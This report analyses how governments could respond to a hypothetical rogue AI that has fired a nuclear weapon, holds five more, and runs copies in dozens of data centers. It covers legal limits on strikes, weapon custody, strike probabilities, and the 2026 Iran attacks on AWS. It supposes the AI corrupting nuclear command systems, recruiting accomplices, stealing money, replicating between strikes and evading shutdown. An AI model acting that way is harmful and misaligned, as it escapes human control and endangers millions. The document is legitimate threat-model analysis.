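A government that could not get consent might try to delete the copies remotely. States disagree about whether this would be legal. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no general rule of sovereignty that would bar a cyber operation just for entering another country's systems. France's defense ministry said in 2019 that unauthorized intrusion into French systems could violate French sovereignty.

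### Self-defense on another state's soil

A strike on an unwilling state's territory is an attack on that state, even if the AI is the only intended target. The UN Charter prohibits force against other states except when the Security Council authorizes it or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". This prohibition is also an obstacle to proposals to bomb a rival's data centers before it builds a dangerous AI.

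The government would first have to show that an armed attack had occurred. A nuclear explosion on its own territory would almost certainly count, even in a desert. An explosion over the open ocean might not be an attack on any state, so the government would have to rely on the threat of another. Many states accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but they disagree about how close it must be. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to destroy a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that the need for such action must be instant and overwhelming and leave no choice of means. A demand with a short deadline, backed by five weapons, might meet that test, though the threat from an AI that had gone quiet probably would not.

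Governments and judges also disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defense against an attacker that is not a state. The Charter does not require an armed attack to come from a state. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council reaffirmed the right of self-defense in resolutions about terrorism, and many governments took this as support for using force against groups like al-Qaida. The International Court of Justice has been more cautious. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's barrier in the West Bank, it described self-defense as a response to an attack by one state on another, though some of its judges disagreed. A year later, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it left open whether a state may defend itself against large attacks by irregular forces.

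Even if self-defense against a non-state attacker is lawful, the host state has its own rights. The United States and several allies argue that a victim may act on the host's territory without permission if the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop the threat. In 2014 Iraq asked for American help against the Islamic State, so the United States could bomb the group there with Iraq's consent. Syria had not consented, so the United States justified its strikes there by telling the UN that the Syrian government could not or would not deal with the group itself.

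Supporters of the test say that no country should have to absorb attacks because its neighbor is weak or uncooperative. Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, object that the test is not in the Charter and lets powerful states decide for themselves when a weaker one has failed. They also point out that the test exposes states to bombing even if they have done nothing wrong. The court held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. A country that is unaware of a copy of the AI hidden on a rented server there has not knowingly allowed this use.

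The American law professor Ashley Deeks proposed in 2012 that a victim should normally seek the host's cooperation, ask it to deal with the threat, and give it reasonable time to respond. For a rogue AI, that request would often settle whether the host was unable to act. Most governments can cut off a building once they have its address, and a victim that knew where to bomb could usually give the host the address instead. The argument for force is stronger if the host has lost control of the area or refuses to act, or if the AI is reading the host's communications and would learn of the request. The last reason is the easiest to abuse, because the victim can hardly prove it without revealing how it knows.

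An AI also differs from the armed groups that these rules concern because it has no legal status. A government might compare it to a dangerous accident and plead "necessity", which can excuse a breach of another state's rights when nothing else would prevent a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker off Cornwall, to burn the oil before it reached the coast. The International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity. But the wreck lay outside any country's territory, and the commission's articles do not allow necessity to excuse aggression. The plea might cover deleting a copy of the AI remotely, but it would be a poor defense for bombing an occupied building in another country.

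Even if the striker won the legal argument, a nuclear-armed host might retaliate for an attack on its territory, whatever the striker said about the target. The host could also mistake an electromagnetic pulse weapon for the start of a nuclear first strike.

### When a civilian building becomes a lawful target

Even a state with the right to use force can lawfully target only some sites. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions provides the usual definition of a military objective. A building qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The United States never joined the protocol but accepts a similar definition.

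If the law treats the AI's attack as military action, a data center running the copy that controls the reserve weapons would fairly clearly meet the first requirement because of how it is being used. A data center holding an idle copy is a harder case. The striker would have to rely on the site's purpose, which lawyers generally take to mean its intended future use, and would need evidence that the AI planned to use that copy.

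The military advantage of destroying one copy out of 50 is also doubtful. Britain and several other states said when they joined the protocol that they would judge the advantage from an attack as a whole, so a strike on one copy could be lawful as part of a campaign likely to disable the AI. But a government that had found only 30 of the 50 sites would struggle to say what definite advantage it expected from bombing them.

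A power plant is a less direct target than the AI's machines, but it might qualify as a military objective if they depended on it. Even then, the protocol forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The same test applies to a data center that has staff inside and serves hospitals. The protocol gives nuclear power stations additional protection, with narrow exceptions. The United States defines targets more broadly than most states and includes some objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort. That definition would do little to justify an attack here, because a rogue AI has no war economy of its own and relies on other people's.

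An attacker must also take feasible precautions, including choosing the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage. If the operator could shut the machines down on request, bombing them would be very hard to justify.

### The US–China incident channel

For the United States, the most important of those phone calls might be to Beijing. All four RAND groups wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. The countries had no such channel at the time, and an earlier attempt had gone badly. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and turned to US export controls, according to attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and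 control of nuclear weapons.

On September 25, 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the two governments also promised another round of talks in or before November.

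Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two countries' lead trade negotiators, are in charge of the US-China AI dialogue, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither commands nuclear forces. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in the same report that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Stolen weights or unexplained agents in a foreign data center might not meet that threshold, although a warning at that stage would be far more useful than one after a nuclear detonation.

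On November 10 Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks but doesn't mention the channel. Bessent then said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By late November there was no public sign that the channel was operating, and it was unclear whether the promised round of talks had taken place.

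With a working channel, Washington could tell Beijing that a rogue AI was running in a Chinese data center and ask for a shutdown, but Beijing would still have to believe the claim. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. This request would require China to turn off its own AI chips on the word of its main competitor.

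## The AI's remaining nuclear weapons as targets

If Beijing or any other government shut down a data center, the AI would lose a copy of itself but still have five nuclear weapons. It could replace the copy within minutes, but not a warhead, which needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium that few states can make. Each weapon the government destroys or recovers therefore reduces the number of explosions that can still happen, whatever the AI's goals and however many copies survive. No other target has this property. Destroying computers would prevent further explosions only if it removed every copy able to fire the weapons and no person or machine would fire them in the AI's absence.

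The government's options for dealing with the weapons depend on custody, meaning who or what physically holds them and carries out an order to fire.

### Who or what holds the weapons

The AI might have corrupted a nuclear-armed state's command system so that it can send orders that look genuine. The weapons would still be in their usual silos, submarines or trucks, with crews who believe they are serving their own government. The government would have to tell those crews and their commanders to ignore further orders, either through a line of communication the AI had not corrupted or by sending officers in person. If that worked, no strike would be needed. A foreign strike would be extremely dangerous, because it would hit the nuclear forces of a state that is itself a victim and probably has many other weapons.

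Disconnecting the AI could still go wrong. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American system for commanding nuclear forces consists of more than 150 smaller systems, including satellites, radars and command centers. An AI would struggle to corrupt them all, but officials would also struggle to identify the ones it had. Cutting communications could also cause the launch that the government was trying to prevent. British submarine commanders who conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed their country open a letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if the national leadership appeared to be gone.

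Persuading the crews also works only if a launch needs their cooperation. Several nuclear states have promised to keep a "human in the loop", but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means and have no way to hold each other to it. A launch would still have a human in the loop if a crew member obeyed a forged order.

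People might also hold the weapons for the AI, whether for money, under blackmail, out of conviction, or because they think they work for someone else. The government would have to reach these people and the places where they store the weapons. Police or soldiers could try to seize the weapons, or the government could offer amnesty to accomplices who hand them over. Someone who learned that their employer was an AI that had just set off a nuclear weapon might well stop helping.

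Recapturing a weapon has a large advantage over striking it, because the government can then check the weapon against the records of the state that lost it. But a raid that reached only some of the accomplices might prompt the others to fire. The weapons could also be somewhere the government would never bomb, such as a large city. Winter-Levy mentioned that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory and leave them there, and an AI's accomplices might do the same.

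The AI might instead control machines that hold the weapons. The nearest existing example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that Russia is developing and that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Because there would be nobody to persuade, the government would have to reach the launcher itself or the link through which the AI controls it. Cutting the link would work if the machine needed an order to fire. It would achieve nothing if a copy of the AI ran on board, and it could be disastrous if the machine fired whenever it lost contact. Soldiers might recapture a launcher parked in a building, but they would be very unlikely to recapture one moving underwater. A strike would be most useful in this case, if someone can find the machine.

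The government might not know which kind of custody it faced, and the AI could hold its five weapons in several ways at once.

### What a disarming strike demands

Strategists call an attack that destroys an enemy's entire nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike". The attacker has to find every weapon, hit all of them before the enemy can use any, and know that it missed none. No state has tried one.

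*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) breaks the task into six requirements. The attacker must stop the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. The list would probably be shorter against five weapons, since a rogue AI is unlikely to have submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once. But the attacker would have to meet every remaining requirement almost perfectly.

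Silos are the easiest targets to find because they do not move. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a policy brief by Lieber and Press, estimates that a single nuclear warhead launched from an American submarine at a hardened silo in a known location had about a 9 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Mobile weapons are much harder to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, although Lieber and Press argue that sensors have improved greatly since then.

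States are also easier targets in peacetime. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, notes that most of a state's weapons are then at known bases, which leaves an attacker only a few submarines to find. He therefore considers a surprise attack the most feasible kind. A government retaliating against a rogue AI could not count on surprise, because the AI would already have fired and could expect retaliation. It would therefore have good reason to move any weapons it could.

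The strike would also have to be fast. Pimpale's plan depends on weapons that arrive in under 10 minutes. Human leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess the warning and order a response, but an AI might need only seconds. Unless the government could blind the AI or cut it off first, the strike would have to reach all five weapons at almost the same time. Winter-Levy pointed out that nobody can rehearse such an operation against the real targets.

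The government would also have to choose between conventional and nuclear weapons. Some critics argue that conventional weapons are now accurate enough to destroy any target whose location is known. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, reply that bad weather, jamming or a target that has moved can make a conventional weapon miss, whereas a nuclear weapon destroys a wide enough area to make up for the error. By their figures, even the weakest American nuclear weapon is at least 60 times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb. They count a strike as successful only if it destroys every weapon it targets, which is the right standard here. But their argument is strongest for hardened silos. A conventional bomb would be enough to destroy a warehouse if the government had the right address, and a nuclear strike would set off a nuclear weapon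 in a country that might have had nothing to do with the attack.

Even with complete cooperation and no enemy, finding a nuclear weapon can take months. In January 1966, an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares, Spain. The United States knew how many bombs it had lost and roughly where, but still took 80 days to recover the last one from the sea.

### Counting launchers in Iran

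The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, shows how hard it is to know what a strike has destroyed. On March 11, Israel's military chief said the campaign had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's ballistic missile launchers (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). Two days later, *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026) cited Israeli and Western estimates that the number of remaining launchers had barely changed during a week of intensive bombing.

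By early April, the United States estimated that about half of Iran's missile launchers remained. *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (Kogan, 2026) explains that this half included launchers that the strikes had buried but not destroyed. Iran was also moving launchers into bunkers and caves, and its decoys left American officials unsure about the launchers they had counted as destroyed, according to Ynetnews. In May, *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported classified assessments that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile sites. The White House rejected that account.

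Some of the rise from a third to 70 percent may be real, since Iran could dig out and repair what the bombing had buried, and some probably reflects different agencies counting different things. Two of the world's best-equipped air forces had months to look and could not agree on how much they had destroyed. In November, American officials still found it difficult to track how many missiles Iran had, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

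Iran had far more than five launchers, and they carried conventional missiles. A search for five weapons could concentrate every satellite and aircraft on a few places. But the campaign against Iran could be useful even if many launchers survived, which is not true of a disarming strike on the AI.

### Whether AI could find hidden weapons

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects AI to make hidden weapons much easier to find by the mid-2030s. He argues that the main obstacle has been money. AI could do most of the design and engineering work that makes military hardware expensive, and a country with a large lead could then afford fleets of radar satellites to track mobile launchers and submarines, as well as underwater drones to follow the submarines. Winter-Levy argued more simply that American agencies already collect more images and signals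 than analysts can read, and that machine learning is good at finding patterns in such data. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures to train on.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, accept part of this. They agree that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites, which now cost $5 million to $10 million each, could watch the earth's surface continuously. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30 percent of the time over land, but radar works at night and through cloud.

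They doubt that anyone could reliably recognize the weapons in all that data. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked exactly like a common semi-truck, and no one could have picked it out in satellite images from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. Hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters could accompany each real one. An adversary might also hold back some of its deceptions in peacetime, so the searching side could not know whether its software would work until it was too late to fix it.

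The disagreement over whether submarines can be detected is partly about physics. Pimpale cites research that radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in certain conditions. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 meters down, produces no detectable surface waves. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

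*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that a country with a large technological lead might manage to destroy a rival's whole arsenal but could not be sure enough of success to take the risk. It also argues that small arsenals are much more exposed than large ones. That seems to apply to an AI with five weapons, especially since it could not easily build more. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) says states can offset better tracking by building more weapons.

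A small arsenal is easier to hide, though. Most of this literature concerns large military vehicles that satellites have watched for years. If an AI had moved its stolen warheads into ordinary trucks, searchers would have no photographs from military parades to help them recognize the vehicles. The searchers would also have to trust their own AI. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons. A president would presumably find such a report harder to believe just after another AI had used a nuclear weapon.

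The published evidence cannot settle the argument, because governments keep their tracking abilities secret. The skeptics have the stronger case for now, since the satellites and drones do not yet exist in the numbers Pimpale describes.

### The odds against five weapons

Let p be the chance that a strike destroys a given weapon. If the five outcomes are independent, their chances multiply, as in the search for the AI's sites, so the chance of destroying all five is p^5. On average, 5 × (1 − p) weapons survive.

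| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all five | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the strike has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each of the five weapons, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one survives, made up of a 33 percent chance that exactly one does and an 8 percent chance that two or more do. For a 99 percent chance of destroying all five, the government would need about a 99.8 percent chance of destroying each.

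Lieber and Press's estimate of about 90 percent for a silo covers only the chance of hitting a weapon in a known place. Suppose the government has an 80 percent chance of finding each weapon, the weapon has a 90 percent chance of still being there when the strike arrives, and the strike then has a 90 percent chance of destroying it. The overall chance of destroying each weapon is then about 65 percent, and the chance of destroying all five falls to 11 percent.

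Missile defenses could intercept some of the weapons that the strike missed. According to Pimpale, the current US system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the AI's weapons were long-range missiles and one interceptor engaged each surviving missile, then at p = 0.9 the chance that none got through would rise from 59 to 79 percent. Firing several interceptors at each missile would raise it further. Missile defenses would not stop a weapon delivered by truck or torpedo.

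If the outcomes are independent, striking each target twice raises p from 0.9 to 0.99, which moves the government from the second row of the table to the third. But if the first bomb failed because the building was empty, the second will fail too.

### When one mistake affects every weapon

The same problem can affect all five weapons together. Suppose all five locations come from one captured file. There is a 90 percent chance that the file is accurate and the strike destroys every weapon, and a 10 percent chance that the AI planted the file and the strike destroys none. Each weapon still has a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, and the average number surviving is still 0.5. But the chance of destroying all five rises from 59 percent to 90 percent, and the chance that all five survive rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. An official who knew only that p was 0.9 could not tell which of the two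 cases applied.

The six-weapon case assumes a reserve of five, but the government would have only an estimate, and an error in it can only make the odds worse. A state that had lost weapons might be too embarrassed to admit how many. If the AI had corrupted a command system, the true number would depend on how many crews would obey a forged order, which nobody could know beforehand.

If there is a 20 percent chance that the AI has one more weapon that nobody has counted, the chance that the strike leaves the AI with none falls from 59 to 47 percent at p = 0.9, and from 95 to 76 percent at p = 0.99. Even if every bomb were certain to destroy its target, the chance would be only 80 percent, and the government could raise it further only by finding out how many weapons the AI had.

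## Striking data centers

A government that doubted it could destroy all five weapons might instead attack the data centers the AI runs on. The AI cannot act without chips and electricity, and most advanced chips are in large buildings that cannot move and take a long time to replace. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, saying that such massive facilities are hard to hide.

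Data centers are a poor substitute for a homeland because an AI could send its weights to another continent in minutes, far faster than a country could move its people. The buildings also belong to someone else, so the AI would lose nothing it had built or paid for. There are also many of them. According to Chan, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has data centers in 39 regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another, so a copy of the AI could run in at least 117 zones at this company alone.

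### Training, running and storing a model

The computing power the AI needs depends on what it is doing. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so developers put them in one place or in a few places with very fast connections. According to *Data Center Warfare*, an article on defending AI infrastructure, training can use more than 100,000 chips drawing about 150 megawatts. (The article's figure is 150,000 megawatts, evidently a mistake for kilowatts.) A single training run could soon need a gigawatt, enough for a city. The technology company G42 is leading work on a campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

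Running a finished model for the public takes about half as much power as training, by the same article's estimate, because the service has to answer huge numbers of people at once. A rogue AI has no customers to serve, so it needs far less power. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would be enough to run one copy, and they draw about 20 kilowatts. A 150-megawatt training site uses 7,500 times as much, and its 100,000 chips could run more than 6,000 copies at 16 chips each.

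Storing the model takes only a drive or two and no electricity.

The largest data centers are therefore the easiest to find and bomb, but a fully trained AI can run without them, and even without the site where its developers trained it. Destroying that site would prevent people, or the AI, from training a more capable AI there, but would leave every copy elsewhere intact.

### Shutting down, seizing, sabotaging or bombing

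The mildest way to stop a data center is for its owner to shut it down. The owner can turn off one customer's machines while leaving everyone else's running, and can restart those machines if the suspicion was wrong. OpenAI stopped the agents in the Hugging Face incident in much this way. But operators manage their machines through software, which a capable AI might have corrupted, so even if the control panel listed a server as off, the operator might have to send someone to pull out the cable to be sure.

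Police or soldiers could also seize the building, disconnect everything by hand, and keep the drives and connection records. Those might show which other sites the copy had contacted and whether it had sent anything to the weapons. But a raid takes time to organize, and the AI's other copies would notice when the site went silent.

Sabotage means making the data center or its software fail, through a cyberattack or by getting someone inside. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested that cyberattacks on a rival country's AI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The chance of avoiding such retaliation is the main reason for a government to choose sabotage when the host country hasn't consented to an attack.

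Sabotage would probably work less well against a rogue AI than against a rival's research project. A saboteur can set back a project by quietly spoiling its training run, but a rogue AI has already finished training. The saboteur would have to delete a running copy from a machine that the copy might be watching. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were skilled at finding security flaws, and a system that can find flaws can often fix them too. If the rogue AI noticed the attack, it might fix the same flaw at every other site.

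Bombing a data center needs no cooperation from its owner or the host country, and corrupted software can't prevent it. But it is also the option most likely to kill people and to start a war with the host country. It may not erase the copy of the AI either, because drives can survive in a ruined building and the AI could restart from them. After an air strike, somebody would still have to search the wreckage or guard it.

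If the government shuts down or seizes a data center, it could still offer to switch some machines back on. Bombing the data center makes the threat to the remaining ones more believable but leaves nothing at that site to give back.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Governments have plenty of experience bombing factories and power stations but very little bombing data centers. According to the Czech news report *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (Centrum.cz, 2026), the March 2026 strikes on AWS were the first military attacks to physically disrupt a very large cloud company's working infrastructure.

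Early on March 1, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. According to Goel (2026), in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, AWS at first reported only that unidentified objects had hit one data center and started a fire. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that it was not clear at the time whether Iran had aimed at AWS. By the end of the month, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published a list of 18 companies they might target, including American technology firms.

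The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. Two of the three availability zones in the UAE were badly impaired. The third kept running, although some of its services suffered indirectly. For customers in the UAE and Bahrain, rented servers, file storage, databases and the tools for managing them became unavailable or unreliable. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists three large banks and two payment companies that reported outages. Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery service with millions of users, also went down.

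Chapple told the Associated Press that Amazon generally sets up its services so that losing one data center hardly matters, because others nearby take over the work. But the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other, and the setup is designed for accidents, such as a fire or power failure, that affect one zone at a time. Christian explains that the usual recovery plans failed when two of the three zones went down together.

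The drones may have destroyed few computers. Centrum.cz reports that an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider describes 14 racks of servers out of service in one UAE building and five more affected. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a large data center has hundreds or thousands. If those counts are close to complete, most of the harm came from lost power, failed cooling and water damage. The document also describes the hit on the second building as indirect, with a smaller fire, whereas AWS had publicly said that drones struck both buildings directly.

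Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 24, and a fire broke out at an AWS-linked site there at the start of April. Damage to a second zone made the whole Bahrain region unavailable. AWS told customers in the spring that it expected repairs in the UAE to take several months. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) mentions a worldwide chip shortage and the risk of renewed strikes as likely causes of delay. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

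The repairs took longer than that. In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). It had run out of ways to recover what customers still had in Bahrain. In the UAE, it was replacing damaged equipment and still trying to recover resources in the other two zones, with no completion date. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) described the same situation in late October, nearly eight months after the first strikes. AWS had promised to report next on Bahrain in early 2027.

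A few drones and missiles thus put data centers out of use for most of a year, even though one of the world's richest companies owned them. The buildings had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which protect against intruders but not explosions overhead. A government that knew where one of the AI's copies was running would find it relatively easy to disable that site.

But much of the software survived. Careem moved to another AWS region overnight and reported a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. AWS began advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first strike, and most had left before the region failed in April. The customers who were disrupted longest had kept everything in one place, some because the law required them to keep data inside the country. An AI with copies at 50 sites would not depend on one location, and it would have no reason to obey laws on where data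 may be stored.

Careem had advantages that a rogue AI might lack. Its engineers had working networks and a company willing to rent them other machines, and nobody was hunting for their software. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first strike and the loss of the cloud region. Iran was not trying to destroy every copy of a program at once, so its campaign is poor evidence of how well an attempt to do that to an AI would work. The permanent loss of data in Bahrain does suggest that such a strike could succeed if the AI had very few copies and the government knew where all of them were.

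### The odds that a copy survives

Suppose a strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. The chances multiply again, so with n sites the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 40 percent with 10 sites and 92 percent with 50. The table gives this chance for other success rates and for an AI with one copy in each of 117 AWS zones.

| Chance of destroying each site | 10 sites | 50 sites | 117 sites |
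|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

A 95 percent success rate against each target, though impressive against almost any other kind of target, would probably not destroy every copy of the AI. If there were 50 copies, two or three would still be running on average, and the AI needs only one to survive. The same success rate would give a 77 percent chance of destroying all five of the AI's reserve weapons.

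These figures assume that the government has found every site. If it has a 95 percent chance of finding each site and a 95 percent chance of destroying each one it finds, the combined chance is about 90 percent per site. The chance that a copy survives at one or more of the 50 sites then rises above 99 percent. If there is also a copy that nobody knows about, such as one on a drive in a desk drawer, the chance is 100 percent.

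Copies can also multiply between strikes, which warheads cannot. Suppose the government attacks in waves, and that each surviving copy has become m copies by the time of the next wave. If p is the chance of destroying each site, the total shrinks on average only when

m × (1 − p) < 1

With p at 0.95, m has to stay below 20. If the AI could double its copies every day, another invented figure, m would pass 20 in a little over four days. The second round of attacks on AWS in Bahrain came 23 days after the first, and the third about a week later. Both gaps would have been far too long to keep m below 20. The AI might grow more slowly, because it would have to find free chips while every cloud company was looking for it. But the government would also have to find the new sites before each wave, which would lower p.

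The least realistic assumption is that each copy's survival is independent of the others', and the government's chances could be better than that assumption implies. Many copies might depend on one cloud company or one set of stolen accounts. Suppose 40 of the 50 copies are running on a single company's machines, and the company shuts them all down at once. The government then has to bomb only 10 sites, and with a 95 percent success rate at each, the chance that a copy survives falls from 92 percent to 40 percent. To do as well by bombing all 50, the government would need a success rate of about 99 percent at each, so the company's cooperation might help as much as a large improvement in the bombing.

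### What a surviving copy could do

A surviving copy would be dangerous mainly if it was connected to the weapons or could make a connection. Sending an order to fire takes hardly any computing power, so a copy on 16 chips could do it as well as one in a gigawatt data center. If the copy on 16 chips controlled the reserve weapons, the government could destroy the other 49 copies and still face the same nuclear threat.

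An AI reduced to 16 chips would still work about as fast on any one task, but it could do far fewer tasks at once. It would have fewer agents to watch networks, break into systems, manage human helpers and look for new machines. A copy that was stored but not running would do none of these things.

The AI's biggest loss would be the ability to improve itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over designing better ones. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. If each copy needed its own 16 chips, they would need 160,000 in total, more than the training site described earlier has. Copies can share chips, so the real number could be much lower, but the effort would still need large data centers, as would training a successor.

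Closing or destroying the largest sites could therefore keep a rogue AI from becoming much more capable, which would be a good reason to do it. But it would not remove the nuclear threat, because the AI would still have its weapons.

The AI might also rebuild. Hendrycks and colleagues think an uncontrolled AI could steal money as North Korea has, which has taken billions of dollars, including cryptocurrency, by hacking. The AI could use the money to spread to scattered data centers and pay for larger projects. The 16 chips needed for each copy cost about $500,000 in 2025, so $50 million would buy enough for 100 more copies, and money would probably not be the main obstacle. Finding a company willing to sell or rent advanced chips to an unknown customer would be much harder after a nuclear detonation, assuming that governments had ordered companies to check their customers.

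### Proposals to strike a rival's AI projects

The best-known published proposals for attacking data centers concern rival states. AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that a country racing for dominance in AI threatens all others. It could use a vastly superior AI to dominate them, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason, they say, to sabotage the project first, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

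Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected others to sabotage the attempt. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, since sabotaging a project is relatively easy. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, allow some visibility into data centers, and build AI facilities far from cities. They consider preparing cyberattacks on data centers a manageable technical problem, and think it is much harder to decide what should trigger an attack and make that clear to the other side.

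Game theory gives some support to the idea that rivals would turn to sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a contest between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would enjoy the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Later versions add repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and preemptive strikes. These results depend on assumed payoffs, and real governments may not have those payoffs or act on them.

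Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, discussed the same possibility in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, and includes a large-scale loss of control among the ways it could shift the balance of power. Press coverage focused on what he wrote about stopping China from reaching AGI first. He called missile and bomb attacks the "final option", with the greatest danger of escalation. He also noted that ordinary munitions can destroy data centers, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

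The recommendations CNAS published are milder than the call to bomb China that some headlines suggested. Under them, the government would run an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. It would also have diplomatic channels with China on AI. Still, Stokes took strikes seriously as an option, which is a notable step for a former White House official.

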